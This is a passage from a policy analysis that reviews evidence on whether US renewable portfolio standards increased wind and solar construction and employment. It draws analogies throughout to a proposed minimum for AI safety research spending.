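The older method produces an estimate only 13% as large as the preferred one. Adjusting for income, prices and voting also matters, more than doubling the newer estimate. Adopting states differ most from the others on these characteristics, and Deschenes and colleagues acknowledge that few comparison states resemble them. The newer estimate therefore relies partly on a guess about how a rich and environmentally minded state would have behaved without an RPS. However, wind capacity in the two groups followed similar paths before adoption, which supports the comparison.

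Their estimates of wind generation look too high given their estimates of capacity. They estimate that the average adopting state generated an extra 6,950 gigawatt-hours a year, which would require the extra 1,220 megawatts of turbines to run at 65% of full output. *Do Renewable Portfolio Standards Deliver Cost Effective Carbon Abatement?*, by Michael Greenstone and Ishan Nath, gives 34% as the usual figure for wind, which would yield about 3,600 gigawatt-hours. The generation estimate's margin of error includes that lower number, so the two results don't strictly conflict, but the capacity estimate seems more reliable.

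Most of the extra capacity appeared late. It averaged 241 megawatts in the first five years, too little to distinguish from zero, and 1,210 megawatts in years 6 to 11. Part of this difference is expected because wind farms last for decades, so capacity accumulates. A state that added 142 extra megawatts every year would average about 430 extra megawatts in the first five years and 1,210 in the next six. The early average was therefore a little over half of what steady construction would have produced.

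A slow start isn't surprising, because targets usually begin low and existing plants can often cover them. Greenstone and Nath add that a few years typically pass between the adoption of a renewable portfolio standard (RPS) and its first binding requirement.

For solar, the preferred estimate is 155 megawatts per adopting state, with a margin of error from about −50 to 360, so it is not distinguishable from zero. Two versions with fewer adjustments give estimates that are, at 201 and 235 megawatts. The preferred estimate does not show that RPS laws had no effect on solar, because large solar farms began to spread only around 2010, after most of these states had adopted their standards. Deschenes and colleagues concede that their data are less well suited to testing for an effect on these farms.

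They also estimate a national total by multiplying roughly 1,000 megawatts by 29 states, which gives 29,000 megawatts, almost 30% of American wind capacity in 2019. They call this calculation simple and crude. It assumes, among other things, that investors would not have built any of the extra wind farms in a different state.

### Studies that find little or no effect

*Funding renewable energy* (Upton and Snyder, 2017) uses synthetic control, which compares each state with an RPS to a weighted mix of states without one, such as 70% of one state and 30% of another. Upton and Snyder chose each mix to match the RPS state's economy, politics and renewable resources. They found no evidence that renewable generation rose more in the RPS states than in their synthetic counterparts, though it rose in both. Because the comparison contains no earlier adopters, the problem with staggered adoption can't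 explain this result.

Munasib (2016) applied synthetic control to individual states that adopted early. The effects varied, and only in Texas did the RPS increase renewable capacity.

Feldman and Levinson (2023), in *Renewable Portfolio Standards*, doubted from the start that mandates had caused most of the growth in renewables, because renewable power exceeded the required amount in most regions. They used both ordinary regressions and instrumental variables. An instrumental variable here changes how much renewable power a renewable portfolio standard (RPS) requires and affects construction only through that requirement, so it can help separate the rule's effect from that of a state's enthusiasm for wind power. In some versions of their analysis, RPS laws increased wind and solar power, but the effects were small.

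Good instruments for an RPS are hard to find. Deschenes and colleagues report that Feldman and Levinson's instruments included the supply of certificates from other states, the output of particular industries and which party controlled the legislature. Party control seems a poor choice, because the same party might also make it easier for wind farms to get permits or tax breaks. This bias would normally make an RPS look more effective than it was, so it doesn't obviously explain the small estimates.

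Greenstone and Nath used data from 1990 to 2015 and grouped the states into 12 regions within which suppliers mostly trade certificates. They tested whether renewables' share of generation departed from its earlier trend after states adopted a renewable portfolio standard (RPS). They estimated that seven years after adoption, the share was 1.3 percentage points lower than it would have been without the RPS, with a margin of error from about 4.5 points lower to about 1.8 points higher.

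Renewables supplied only 2.35% of electricity before adoption, so a true fall of 1.3 points would have wiped out more than half of that share. The estimate more likely reflects the noise in a comparison of 12 regions. By the seventh year, the average standard required the renewable share to be 2.2 points higher than before adoption. The upper end of the estimate's margin of error is close to 2.2 points, so it is hard to tell from these data whether the standards achieved nothing or caused most of the required growth.

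In the same analysis, the share of coal and petroleum also fell by 15 points and the share of natural gas rose by about as much, which is odd because the standards required only 2.2 points of new renewable power. Greenstone and Nath suggest that adding renewables changed which fossil plants run and when. Cheap shale gas may also have reached some regions at about the time they adopted standards. If so, the comparison has not fully isolated the effect of the RPS, and its estimate for renewables deserves less weight too. In a newer abstract of the paper, Greenstone and Nath describe the emissions estimates as sensitive to specification.

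Deschenes and colleagues reply that studies with data ending in 2015 miss the most important years. They write that the average state's requirement, net of existing generation, doubled between 2015 and 2019, while national wind capacity grew by 40%. In a footnote, however, they give the increase in stringency over those years as 22% or 38%, depending on the measure. The missing years probably matter, but perhaps less than a doubling would suggest.

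Deschenes and colleagues did not publish the obvious test, which is to apply their method to data that stop in 2015. Fullerton and Ta ran a similar test, using the same estimator on data that end in 2015, and found no effect on combined wind and solar generation. Deschenes and colleagues suggest that Fullerton and Ta missed the effect because they did not separate wind from solar. This is not very convincing, since a large effect on wind plus a small positive effect on solar should still give a large effect. The shorter period and differences in the state characteristics that each study adjusts for are better explanations.

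### Capacity that moves between states

The studies may also disagree because they measure different areas. Deschenes and colleagues count wind farms state by state, whereas Greenstone and Nath measure renewable generation across trading regions. If an RPS attracts a wind farm that investors would otherwise have built in a neighbouring state, capacity rises in the adopting state without rising in the region, so both results could be right. Bento and colleagues' simulation, in which Colorado's standard draws capital from Kansas, predicts such displacement, but the regional estimate is too imprecise to confirm it.

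A tighter standard in one state can also make construction more profitable in other states, because it raises the price of certificates across the trading area. Hollingsworth and Rudik (2019) studied this channel by estimating how individual power plants respond to demand for certificates. Ji, Li and colleagues report in *Cleaner bills, cleaner air* that Hollingsworth and Rudik found that a 1% increase in a state's renewable target produces between $100,000 and more than $100 million in benefits from cleaner air, depending on the size of the state. This finding doesn't measure new capacity, but it suggests that demand for certificates changes how plants operate.

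To account for trade between states, Deschenes and colleagues calculated how much demand for certificates the plants in each state could serve. They took the state's own requirement, subtracted the eligible generation that existed before the law, and added the unmet requirements of states to which its plants could sell. Wind capacity rose by 671 megawatts once this demand became positive and by 1,120 once it exceeded the average. The effect on wind therefore remains when trade is included, although these checks can't show whether the extra wind farms would otherwise have been built in another state.

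A study of jobs in California could understate or overstate how many researchers a state safety floor added. It would miss any researchers whom developers funded in Britain to comply, and it would count researchers who had only moved to California as new.

### Measuring what a standard requires

Many studies treat an RPS as something a state either has or lacks, or they use the percentage written in the law. Both can be misleading. Yin and Powers (2009), in *Renewable Portfolio Standards*, calculated how much additional renewable power each law demanded:

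$$\text{incremental share} = \frac{N \times C \times S - E}{S}$$

Here N is the percentage in the law, C is the fraction of electricity sales the law covers, S is total sales, and E is the existing generation that counts towards the target.

Two imaginary states each sell 100 million megawatt-hours of electricity a year. One has a 10% standard, exempts utilities with 40% of sales, and already has 4 million megawatt-hours of eligible generation. Its suppliers need 6 million megawatt-hours, of which 2 million must be new, so the incremental share is 2%. The other state has a 5% standard that covers all utilities and accepts only new plants, so its incremental share is 5%, two and a half times the first state's, even though its headline target is half as high.

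State renewable standards differ in how many utilities they cover and how much new generation they require. According to Yin and Powers, Montana's standard applied only to utilities that together made 45% of electricity sales, while Maryland's applied to all utilities. Greenstone and Nath calculate that New Hampshire required 11.5% renewable power seven years after adoption but already had 7.5%. Across the states they studied, the average requirement at that point was 5.6%, or 2.2% after subtracting existing generation.

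Using a measure that accounts for differences between renewable portfolio standard (RPS) laws, Yin and Powers found that these laws significantly increased renewable power. The effect disappeared when they ignored those differences. They also found that unrestricted certificate trading can considerably weaken an RPS's effect in its own state, as one would expect if suppliers buy certificates from out of state.

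Deschenes and colleagues report that, in the later published version of Yin and Powers's study, renewables' share of electricity rose by 0.6 percentage points for each extra point required. Another study they cite found a rise of 0.3 points. Deschenes and colleagues themselves estimate that wind's share of capacity rises by 0.41 points for each point of the target. These figures use different measures, but all are well below one, which suggests that roughly half of what a law requires may be additional within the state. However, Yin and Powers used two-way fixed effects, so the problem with staggered adoption applies to their estimate too.

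The formula also applies to a safety floor. Suppose AI companies spend $100 billion a year on research, and a 10% floor covers developers who spend $60 billion of that. Those developers must spend $6 billion on safety. If they already spend $2.4 billion, the floor requires $3.6 billion of new spending, or 3.6% of the industry's research spending. Anyone evaluating the law should use 3.6%, so someone must record what counts as safety spending before the law takes effect.

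Ji and colleagues examined the text of RPS laws passed between 1990 and 2018 and looked for four features that make a standard weaker than its headline percentage:

- exemptions for some suppliers
- multipliers, which award extra credit for some kinds of power
- eligibility for technologies that emit carbon
- voluntary targets

Multipliers can greatly reduce the amount of renewable power a standard requires. In an example from Yin and Powers, Arizona gave one and a half certificates for each megawatt-hour of renewable power generated in the state. A supplier that complied using only in-state renewable power could therefore meet a 15% standard with 10%.

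Ji and colleagues call a standard "clean" if it has none of the four features and "discrepant" if it has at least one. Five to nine years after adoption, the share of electricity from wind and solar had risen by 2.9 percentage points under discrepant standards and had not changed under clean ones. If stricter rules produce more construction, one would expect the opposite. Coal and oil's share fell more under clean standards, by 11.4 points compared with 4.9 under discrepant ones, and natural gas replaced much of it.

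Several things could explain the surprising result on wind and solar. Windy states may have passed looser laws and built wind farms for other reasons. Arizona-style multipliers weaken the percentage but reward construction inside the state, while suppliers under clean standards may have bought certificates from elsewhere. A law with a trivial exemption also gets the same label as one with a huge exemption. Ji and colleagues leave out Texas, the one early adopter where Munasib found more renewable capacity, because its law sets a target for capacity instead of a share of sales. It is therefore risky to conclude that loopholes help, but the result does show that closing them may not increase the activity lawmakers care about most if companies can comply another way.

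### What "reliably" can mean

An average of 1,000 extra megawatts per state could mean that all 30 states gained about 1,000, or that three gained 10,000 each and the rest gained nothing. Munasib's finding for Texas suggests that the gains were uneven, at least among early adopters. An estimate that excludes Texas would be a useful check, but Deschenes and colleagues don't report one.

The evidence suggests that if many states adopt a renewable portfolio standard (RPS) and keep raising the target, they will probably end up with more wind power than they would otherwise have had. It can't reliably predict how much construction any one state's law will produce by a given date. The evidence for wind also comes mainly from one careful study, whose result depends on its adjustments for income, prices and politics.

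The effect of an RPS varies by technology because suppliers can usually choose how to comply. When most standards took effect, wind was cheaper and less risky than solar in much of the country, so it makes sense that the clearest effect is on wind. Delaware also wanted solar and set a separate minimum for it by law. Similarly, AI developers would probably meet a general minimum for safety work with the cheapest work that an auditor would accept, so legislators who wanted a particular kind of research would have to specify it.

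The delay would probably apply only partly to AI. Wind farms need land, permits and power lines, whereas a developer can move chips to a safety team much faster, though training new researchers still takes years. Low early targets would cause the same delay in AI as they did in electricity. If a compute floor started at about 5%, as the AI Futures Project suggests, a company already devoting 6% of its compute to safety would not have to change anything at first, and an evaluation in those years would find no effect even if the later targets worked. It would be better to start measuring when the floor first exceeds what each company was already doing, much as Deschenes and colleagues dated the effect from the first year of positive certificate demand.

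## Mandates and market demand in the record of renewable construction

The United States generated 836 terawatt-hours more electricity from wind, solar and other non-hydropower renewables in 2025 than in 2000. State mandates required 332 terawatt-hours of that increase, or 40%, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's annual review, *U.S. State Electricity Resource Standards* (Barbose 2026). This figure covers renewable portfolio standards (RPS) and clean electricity standards, which typically also count nuclear power and fossil plants that capture their carbon.

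Barbose also finds that power plants linked to mandates make up 167 gigawatts, or 44%, of the renewable capacity that developers have added since 2000. The share was 60–70% in earlier years and fell to 34% in 2025, when about 15 of 43 new gigawatts were linked to mandates. Those 15 gigawatts were only slightly below the previous year's record, so the share fell mainly because other construction grew faster.

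### What the two counts measure

Barbose's 40% figure compares the growth that mandates required with the growth that occurred. Barbose does not claim that mandates caused 40% or 44% of the growth. If a state required 10 new terawatt-hours and got 25, the method counts 10 as required even if investors would have built all 25 without the law, which would overstate the mandate's effect. The method can also understate the effect, because it leaves out plants built ahead of rising targets, such as a wind farm opened in 2025 to meet a 2028 target, and plants that developers built without a requirement because earlier mandates had given them experience or customers.

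Whether a plant counts toward the 44% depends on who buys its power. If a utility with an RPS duty owns the plant or has a contract for its output, the whole plant counts, even if the utility chose it only because it was the cheapest option. If another company buys the power, the plant counts when at least one state has certified it to sell renewable energy certificates for compliance, whether or not it sells any. The 44% is therefore an upper limit on the share of capacity that suppliers use to comply. The share that mandates caused could be higher, because they might also have encouraged plants that no supplier uses for compliance.

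In a rough national calculation, Deschenes and colleagues attribute almost 30% of American wind capacity in 2019 to renewable portfolio standard (RPS) laws. Barbose links just under half of wind growth since 2000 to these mandates. The periods differ, but it makes sense that the first figure is lower if investors would have built some of the mandate-linked wind farms anyway. The link to mandates is much closer for geothermal power, where 89% of new capacity serves RPS needs, mostly in California and Nevada.

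### Texas and the Northeast

Texas met its final renewable portfolio standard target in 2008, seven years early, and developers kept building. Carbon Brief's *How US renewable-energy growth persists despite federal policy uncertainty* (2026), a guest post by University of Maryland researchers, puts the state's renewable capacity at nearly 90 gigawatts in 2025. It attributes the growth to a deregulated power grid, lighter permitting, plentiful wind and sun, and falling costs.

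The Texas renewable portfolio standard may still have contributed to early construction. Munasib found that it increased renewable capacity, unlike the standards of the other early adopters he studied. But it required nothing new after 2008, so it could have contributed to later construction only through lasting effects, such as a supply of experienced developers.

In the Northeast, which here means New England and New York, almost all new renewable capacity serves a mandate. Much of the recent construction is solar panels on customers' own premises and community solar, in which several customers share a project. Required growth has exceeded actual growth in the region, and suppliers have covered part of the gap with imports. New England certificates sell for about $40 per megawatt-hour. A wind farm that sold its power for $35 per megawatt-hour would more than double its revenue by also selling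 certificates. Investors probably would not have built as much without that money.

But the Northeast is a fairly small market. Texas has had far more construction, and a much smaller share of it is linked to a mandate. That share is therefore a poor guide to how much gets built, and a lawmaker who judged RPS laws by it alone would rank the Northeast above Texas.

The penalty for missing certificates also matters. Barbose attributes large shortfalls in Delaware and Maryland to penalties that are low compared with those in nearby states. Solar certificates are heavily oversupplied in New Hampshire, Pennsylvania and Virginia, where the separate minimums for solar are only 0.3% to 0.7% of sales.

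By analogy, a low penalty could weaken a safety floor. An AI developer that would have to spend another $600 million on safety might prefer to pay a $100 million fine.

### Companies that buy without a legal duty

Corporate power purchase agreements and green tariffs, under which a utility sells renewable power to a business customer, accounted for 33% of new renewable capacity in 2025, or about 14 gigawatts. This was nearly as much as the capacity linked to mandates. Only about 2 of those 14 gigawatts were certified to sell certificates for RPS compliance. Utilities in states without an RPS accounted for another 10 gigawatts.

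The Clean Energy Buyers Association, a group for corporate buyers, notes in *Corporate Demand Drives Clean Energy* (2025) that the vast majority of recently built projects had a buyer under contract. This suggests that developers need a committed buyer, though another buyer, such as a utility, might have signed if a company hadn't.

The most common corporate contract is a virtual PPA, which sets a price without delivering power to the company. If the agreed price is $40 per megawatt-hour and the market price is $30, the company pays the plant the $10 difference. If the market price is $50, the plant pays the company $10. These payments steady the plant's income. pv magazine's *Corporate buyers are the core engine driving the U.S. renewable energy transition* (2025) reports that the association and a data company analysed 251 wind and solar projects and found that these contracts reduced the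 number in financial distress. The association has an interest in that result, but the result is plausible.

*Corporate Power Purchase Agreements and Renewable Energy Growth* (Backstrom, Gillenwater and colleagues, 2023) covers 2,313 American counties from 1990 to 2021. It estimates how much a county's renewable capacity rose with each megawatt of new capacity under a power purchase agreement, after adjusting for income, population density, gas prices, the strictness of renewable portfolio standards and other factors. An estimate of 1 means that capacity rose only by the size of the contracted plant. The paper treats estimates clearly above 1 as a sign of additional construction.

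| Capacity counted | Companies and other non-utility buyers | Utilities |
|---|---|---|
| All renewables | 1.57 MW | 1.39 MW |
| Solar | 1.58 MW | 2.29 MW |
| Wind | 1.10 MW | 0.92 MW |

In their abstract, Backstrom and colleagues write that non-utility contracts generally have a smaller effect than utility contracts. Their estimates support this only in part. Utility contracts had a clearly larger effect on renewables' share of a county's capacity and a larger estimated effect on solar capacity, though the solar difference could be due to chance. For total renewable capacity, the non-utility estimate is higher, and only that estimate is clearly above 1. Neither wind estimate can be distinguished from 1. The non-utility group also includes universities and government bodies, so the estimates don't isolate the effect of companies' contracts.

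A more basic problem is that a result of 1 does not show whether the contract caused the plant to be built. Capacity rises by one megawatt when a one-megawatt plant opens, whether or not it needed the contract. Backstrom and colleagues acknowledge that they could not observe projects that never got funding. Results above 1 could mean that contracts attracted further plants, or that developers were all building in the same sunny counties. The result for utility solar contracts was 2.33 in the sunnier half of counties and 0.53 in the other half, which fits the second explanation at least as well. The study also uses two-way fixed effects, which can mislead when contracts start at different times. The study is therefore weak evidence that corporate PPAs added capacity, and weaker evidence that they added less than utility PPAs.

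Companies can also buy certificates without buying any power. Backstrom and colleagues did not test these purchases, but they cite several earlier studies that found voluntary certificates unlikely to have led to more renewable generation. The timing of payment probably explains much of this. A developer can show a lender a long PPA before construction starts, whereas a company that buys last year's certificates from an existing wind farm is paying for power it has already generated. Either purchase lets the company claim to use renewable power.

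A safety floor could have the same problem if it let developers comply by paying for research already under way elsewhere. A commitment to fund a new research team for several years would be closer to a power purchase agreement.

Voluntary purchases can also help other firms comply. Suppose a company signs a PPA with a solar farm and receives certificates that are valid for an RPS. Barbose points out that the company can sell these to an electricity supplier and replace them with cheaper voluntary certificates. The company can still claim to use green power, and the supplier no longer needs to support another plant. If the RPS was binding, the company's contract may have displaced construction that the law would otherwise have caused.

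### Whether mandates created the later market

Supporters of mandates can argue that early requirements led to more construction, that construction made wind and solar cheaper, and that lower costs then let the market grow without requirements. This order of events fits Carbon Brief's account, in which state and federal policies helped renewables grow between 2010 and 2020 and falling costs have become more important since then. But the same sequence would have occurred if construction in other countries had lowered costs.

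How much American mandates lowered costs depends on how much of the world's capacity they caused. Suppose costs fall by 20% each time the world's total installed capacity doubles, and other countries would have built the same amount regardless. If the mandates caused a tenth of that total, costs would be about 3.5% higher without them. If they caused half, costs would be 25% higher. Solar panels trade internationally, so a fall in their price in Texas is poor evidence of what an American mandate achieved.

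The history of solar power gives another reason for doubt. Backstrom and colleagues observe that wind capacity grew roughly in step with the strictness of RPS laws, while solar lagged and spread widely only once it became cost-competitive. They conclude that RPS laws appear to be the main driver of wind. But their own charts show similar wind capacity in counties with PPAs whether or not the state had an RPS, which is evidence against that conclusion.

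Mandates may have influenced local costs, such as permitting and installation, more than equipment prices. Developers across the country can buy similar equipment at similar prices, so researchers could compare local costs in states that adopted a renewable portfolio standard (RPS) early with those in similar states that did not. If local costs fell faster in the RPS states, and construction beyond the requirement then grew faster there too, the argument that mandates helped create market demand would be much stronger. Researchers would also need to follow individual developers, since a company that learned to build wind farms in Texas could use that knowledge in Oklahoma.

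Federal tax credits are another possible cause of the later market, and their removal may help separate the causes. Oregon Attorney General's *AG Rayfield Leads Coalition Supporting Challenge to IRS Energy Policy* gives 4 July 2026 as the expiry date. If mandates can replace the credits, construction should fall less in states where a renewable portfolio standard still requires new plants. If falling costs are enough, Texas should keep building without credits or a mandate.

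The results will take time because developers could qualify for the credits by starting construction and finish the projects later. New England may also be a poor test of mandates in general. Its certificates already sell for just below what suppliers in the larger states must pay for each certificate they lack, so the price can't rise much to make up for a lost credit.

Requiring AI safety research might similarly make later safety research cheaper. This seems plausible for testing tools and methods that developers publish, since other companies could reuse them. It is much less plausible for work that each company keeps to itself.

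### What mandates cost and how long they last

RPS compliance costs average about 5% of electricity bills, but they are below 1% in seven states and above 10% in four. Barbose defines them as what suppliers pay beyond what they would have paid without the mandate. The highest costs come from separate solar minimums in states where solar certificates are expensive. The figures omit some costs and benefits, and for many utilities they depend on estimates of what other power would have cost. They may leave out some of the costs included in Greenstone and Nath's estimate of an 11% rise in electricity prices.

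Such costs make mandates a political target, though most have survived so far. Since January 2025, state lawmakers and regulators have enacted 16 of the 187 proposals that Barbose counts, and only six made major changes. Maine and Virginia expanded their requirements, Connecticut and North Carolina weakened theirs, New York removed the wider climate targets that its standards are based on, and Arizona voted to repeal its RPS. Existing laws require about 70 terawatt-hours of new supply a year until 2030, compared with about 20 a year recently, so the mandates' share of construction could rise again if states keep and enforce them.

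Arizona's utility regulators voted unanimously on 4 March 2026 to repeal the state's renewable energy mandate. In *ACC Votes to Eliminate Renewable Energy Standard and Tariff (REST) Rules* (2026), the Arizona Corporation Commission argues that renewables can now compete without help and that utilities have already met the 15% target. It also objects to the cost. Three utilities had collected more than $2.3 billion in customer surcharges to meet the mandate. One of them, Arizona Public Service, had paid $1.125 billion under a 30-year contract with the Solana solar plant, $274.3 million more than the power's market value.

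Attorney General Kris Mayes, a former commissioner, disapproved the repeal, saying the commission had broken its own rulemaking process. The commission denies that she has the power to block the repeal, and in late May authorised its lawyers to explore further action, according to the Arizona Corporation Commission's *ACC to Explore Options After Disapproval of Renewable Energy Standard and Tariff* (2026).

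In July the commission also repealed its standards for saving electricity. *Arizona utility regulators gut energy efficiency standards* reports that the commission's chair, Nick Myers, argued that many of the programmes gave home builders and others money for what they would have done anyway. AI developers could make the same argument against a minimum for safety spending once their own spending had passed it.

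Arizona's renewable mandate may have increased construction in its early years even if the state keeps building solar farms after a repeal. According to the law firm Holland & Hart's *Arizona Pulls the Plug on Renewable Mandates* (2026), the requirement stopped rising at 15% of electricity sales. After that, utilities needed more renewable power only when sales grew. Removing a target that utilities have already met should have little immediate effect on large solar farms, but it could have more effect on rooftop solar and other customer programmes, which the surcharge helped to fund.

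Plants built under the mandate can keep running after a repeal, and Arizona Public Service's customers will pay for Solana's power for at least 17 more years. Safety research would be less protected from repeal. If a legislature repealed a safety floor, a developer could move its chips to capability research almost immediately and reassign its researchers soon afterwards. Published findings would remain, but further research would depend on the developer's willingness to fund it.

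## Studies of employment under mandates

A mandate that leads to new wind farms also gives people work building and running them, and politicians have often promoted renewable portfolio standards (RPS) as a source of jobs. The size of the gain depends on whether one counts gross jobs, the number of people working on the required projects, or net jobs, the change in total employment.

Suppose a mandate leads to a wind farm that employs 100 people. Sixty of them come from gas plants that now run less and don't replace them. Another 25 come from building firms, which replace them with unemployed people. The last 15 were unemployed. The farm has created 100 gross jobs but only 40 net jobs. If it also raises electricity prices and a nearby factory lays off 10 people as a result, the net gain falls to 30.

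A safety spending floor for AI developers would aim to increase the number of people doing safety research anywhere, rather than total employment. A programmer who leaves an advertising company to do AI safety research would add to that number but may add nothing to total employment. Hiring existing safety researchers away from universities would leave the number unchanged. The employment evidence from energy therefore applies to a floor only by analogy, and a finding that a mandate created no net jobs would not show that a floor had failed.

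### Where the figure of 200,000 jobs comes from

The best-known gross job count comes from two American national laboratories. In *A Retrospective Analysis of the Benefits and Impacts of U.S. Renewable Portfolio Standards* (2016), Wiser, Barbose and colleagues linked nearly 200,000 domestic jobs, with an average salary of $60,000, to compliance with these standards in 2013.

They started with plants built after each state passed its law and counted their output only up to the amount the law required. That came to 98 terawatt-hours, or 2.4% of American electricity. They added the construction of about 5,600 megawatts a year, the average for 2013 and 2014. They fed both into models that estimate how many jobs spending on a power plant supports on site, at suppliers, and at businesses where workers spend their wages.

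A hypothetical solar project shows how such a model works. The project costs $100 million and employs 350 installers for a year. It buys $60 million of equipment, half of it from American factories, where each $200,000 of sales supports one job. That adds 150 jobs. The workers spend their wages in shops and restaurants, which adds perhaps 200 more, bringing the total to 700. Every step adds jobs, and the model doesn't account for what the installers would otherwise have been doing or what electricity customers would have bought with the $100 million.

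Wiser and colleagues leave out jobs lost at fossil plants and the effects of changes in electricity rates, and they see little reason to expect a sizeable net effect on national employment in either direction. They also don't attribute all the plants to the mandates. Their jobs figure is therefore gross, since some of the workers would have had other jobs and investors would have built some of the plants without a law. The figure also depends on timing, because construction jobs end when the plant opens. Much of the on-site work in 2013 was on solar farms in California.

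### Total employment in states with a mandate

Forecasts made before the fact mostly promised gains. Boampong, Knapp and Phillips (2016), in *The Effect of Renewable Portfolio Standards on State-Level Employment*, cite a review of 28 state studies, all of which projected more jobs. Two later forecasts predicted losses, including nearly 17,500 jobs in Oregon. Boampong and colleagues wanted to know what had actually happened, so they compared monthly employment in all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1990 to 2009. Their main equation is

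$$\log(\text{employment}_{it}) = \beta\,\text{RPS}_{it} + \delta X_{it} + \alpha_i + d_t$$

Here $\text{RPS}_{it}$ is 1 if state i has a mandatory standard in month t, and $\alpha_i$ and $d_t$ are the state and year terms of the two-way fixed effects method. $X_{it}$ contains the state's population, economic output, education and sources of electricity. The estimate of β is 0.0004, which corresponds to a 0.04% increase in total employment under an RPS, and it is far from statistically significant.

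Boampong and colleagues' data are too imprecise to support their conclusion that job losses elsewhere in the state fully offset the jobs the policy created. The margin of error is roughly 1% of state employment either way, or more than 30,000 jobs in an average RPS state. The laboratories' 200,000 gross jobs, spread over 29 states, come to about 7,000 per state, or 0.2% of its employment. Even if an RPS had created all of those jobs with no losses anywhere, this study would probably not have detected the gain.

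Another problem is that the equation holds constant both economic output and the share of a state's electricity that comes from renewables, which a mandate is meant to change. If an RPS creates jobs by getting wind farms built, much of that effect may be attributed to the controls rather than to β.

The data also cover only the early years of most mandates. Of the 26 states that Boampong and colleagues count as having a mandate, 15 adopted it in 2004 or later, which leaves at most six years of data for each of those states. Deschenes and colleagues found that most of the extra wind capacity appeared only in the sixth year or later.

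Boampong and colleagues' second method used Democratic control of the legislature to predict which states would adopt an RPS. They estimated that employment fell by 4.3%, or about 140,000 jobs in an average RPS state, with a margin of error that includes zero. A renewable mandate surely did not reduce employment that much. Party control is already a doubtful instrument in studies of capacity, and it is probably no better here.

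### Factories that pay for the power

A mandate can also reduce employment at businesses that buy electricity. Wolverton, Shadbegian and Gray (2022), in *The U.S. Manufacturing Sector's Response to Higher Electricity Prices*, used confidential census records on about 118,000 factories from 1992 to 2015. They matched factories in RPS states to similar ones elsewhere by industry, size, age and local air-quality rules. They first estimated how much an RPS raised the price each factory paid for electricity, then estimated how factories responded to higher prices.

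A typical renewable portfolio standard (RPS) raised the price of electricity by 1.8%. For each 1% rise in price, factories used about 0.7% less electricity and cut employment by 0.067%. A typical RPS therefore reduced manufacturing employment by about 0.13% and hours worked by about 0.17%. The average factory in the data has 224 workers, so this is less than a third of a job per factory. In industries that use a lot of energy and compete with imports, the job loss is closer to 0.18%.

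The estimated effect on jobs depends mostly on the size of the price increase. Greenstone and Nath's estimate of 11% would imply a loss of about 0.7% of manufacturing jobs if factories paid the full increase. But Wolverton and colleagues point out that Greenstone and Nath found a statistically significant price increase only for households, and no significant difference in manufacturing employment seven years after a law passed. Prices recorded at individual factories also seem a better guide to what factories pay than state averages.

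The study's second step uses the electricity price each factory paid two years earlier to separate the effect of prices on employment from the effect of a busy factory on local prices. The weakness of this method is that a local boom or slump lasting more than two years could influence both the earlier price and current employment. The estimate also covers only the effects of mandates through electricity prices, so it would not count jobs that a factory added to make wind turbine parts because of a mandate.

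### Places where wind and solar went up

Chan and Zhou (2024), in *Charged Up*, find much bigger effects, but they measure how a local labour market changes when solar and wind capacity grows there, whatever the reason. Their study covers the continental United States from 2005 to 2019, divided into 721 commuting zones, areas within which most people both live and work.

Developers may choose places that are already growing, so Chan and Zhou predict capacity from things that local employers don't control. For solar they multiply a zone's sunshine by its area, and for wind they use wind speed. They combine these with the state's RPS obligation in each year and the federal tax credit for wind. The RPS helps predict when and where capacity grows, but they don't estimate how an RPS affects employment.

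Chan and Zhou found that a 10% increase in a zone's solar capacity raised employment by 0.29%, and a 10% increase in wind capacity raised it by 0.14%. For an average zone in 2019, they convert this to 1,143 jobs from about 12 extra megawatts of solar and 369 jobs from about 41 extra megawatts of wind. Employment stayed higher in the years after the first solar farm opened, but they can't tell whether one farm has a permanent effect, because most zones that built one kept building more.

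*Understanding the decarbonization and labor market implications of renewable energy policy*, from emLab, describes two stages of research at the University of California, Santa Barbara. The first was the study of capacity by Deschenes and colleagues, and the second compared wind and solar construction with labour market conditions county by county. Malloy (2023), in *Essays in Public Economics*, reports the results for wind from work with Deschenes on 55,000 turbines built between 2000 and 2019. They found a small but durable gain in the regional economy and estimated that 150 gigawatts of new wind power would create close to 164,000 jobs.

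Dividing jobs by megawatts makes the estimates easier to compare. The table also includes two estimates from the Great Plains Institute, which compared a spending model's output for a 100-megawatt wind plant in Colorado with its own statistical estimate for the surrounding county.

| Estimate | What it counts | Jobs per megawatt |
|---|---|---|
| Great Plains Institute, spending model | Gross jobs from a wind plant | 4.1 |
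| Great Plains Institute, statistical model | Change in the county's employment, wind | About 1 |
| Malloy | Jobs expected from new wind power | 1.1 |
| Chan and Zhou | Change in the commuting zone's employment, wind | 9 |
| Chan and Zhou | Change in the commuting zone's employment, solar | 95 |

The two county-based estimates for wind are close. They miss people who live or work across the county line, so they may be a little low. The spending model gives about four times as many jobs, partly because it includes those people and partly because it doesn't account for how the local labour market responds to a large project.

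The 95 jobs per megawatt can't all be in building and maintaining solar panels, since a 100-megawatt solar farm would then employ 9,500 people. Chan and Zhou suggest that solar attracts other employers, and they do find that growth in manufacturing employment was more than twice the average. Their method may also exaggerate the effect. It assumes that a 10% increase in capacity has the same percentage effect everywhere, so a few megawatts near a large city are counted as creating a great many jobs. Sunny places might also have attracted people and businesses for other reasons. Local gains seem likely to me, but their estimated size does not seem credible.

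Losses elsewhere also offset some of the local gain. When solar capacity grew in a zone, its working-age population rose, and employment in neighbouring zones fell slightly. Chan and Zhou warn that the growth in manufacturing may be zero-sum, with factories moving from one region to another. If so, adding up local gains would overstate the national gain.

None of these local studies estimates a mandate's effect on jobs, but the two Santa Barbara estimates can be combined to give a rough figure. Deschenes and colleagues attribute about 29,000 megawatts of wind capacity to RPS laws. At 1.1 jobs per megawatt, that is about 32,000 jobs. The capacity figure is unsettled, since an earlier version of the study, in Malloy's dissertation, estimates the average effect at 586 megawatts per state, about half the 1,220 in the published version.

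Manufacturing losses offset some of these gains. If about 9 million people work in factories in RPS states, a loss of 0.13% is about 12,000 jobs, which leaves a net gain of 20,000, or about 0.02% of employment in those states. This estimate leaves out solar, fossil plants and the other things households would have bought with the money, so even its sign is uncertain. But it suggests why Boampong and colleagues found no effect, since no comparison of state employment totals could detect one that small.

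### A law that requires a job to exist

A renewable portfolio standard creates jobs only as a by-product, whereas the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires some organisations to fill a particular role. Since May 2018, public authorities have had to appoint a data protection officer, as have companies whose core business involves monitoring people or handling sensitive data on a large scale. Those that don't can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

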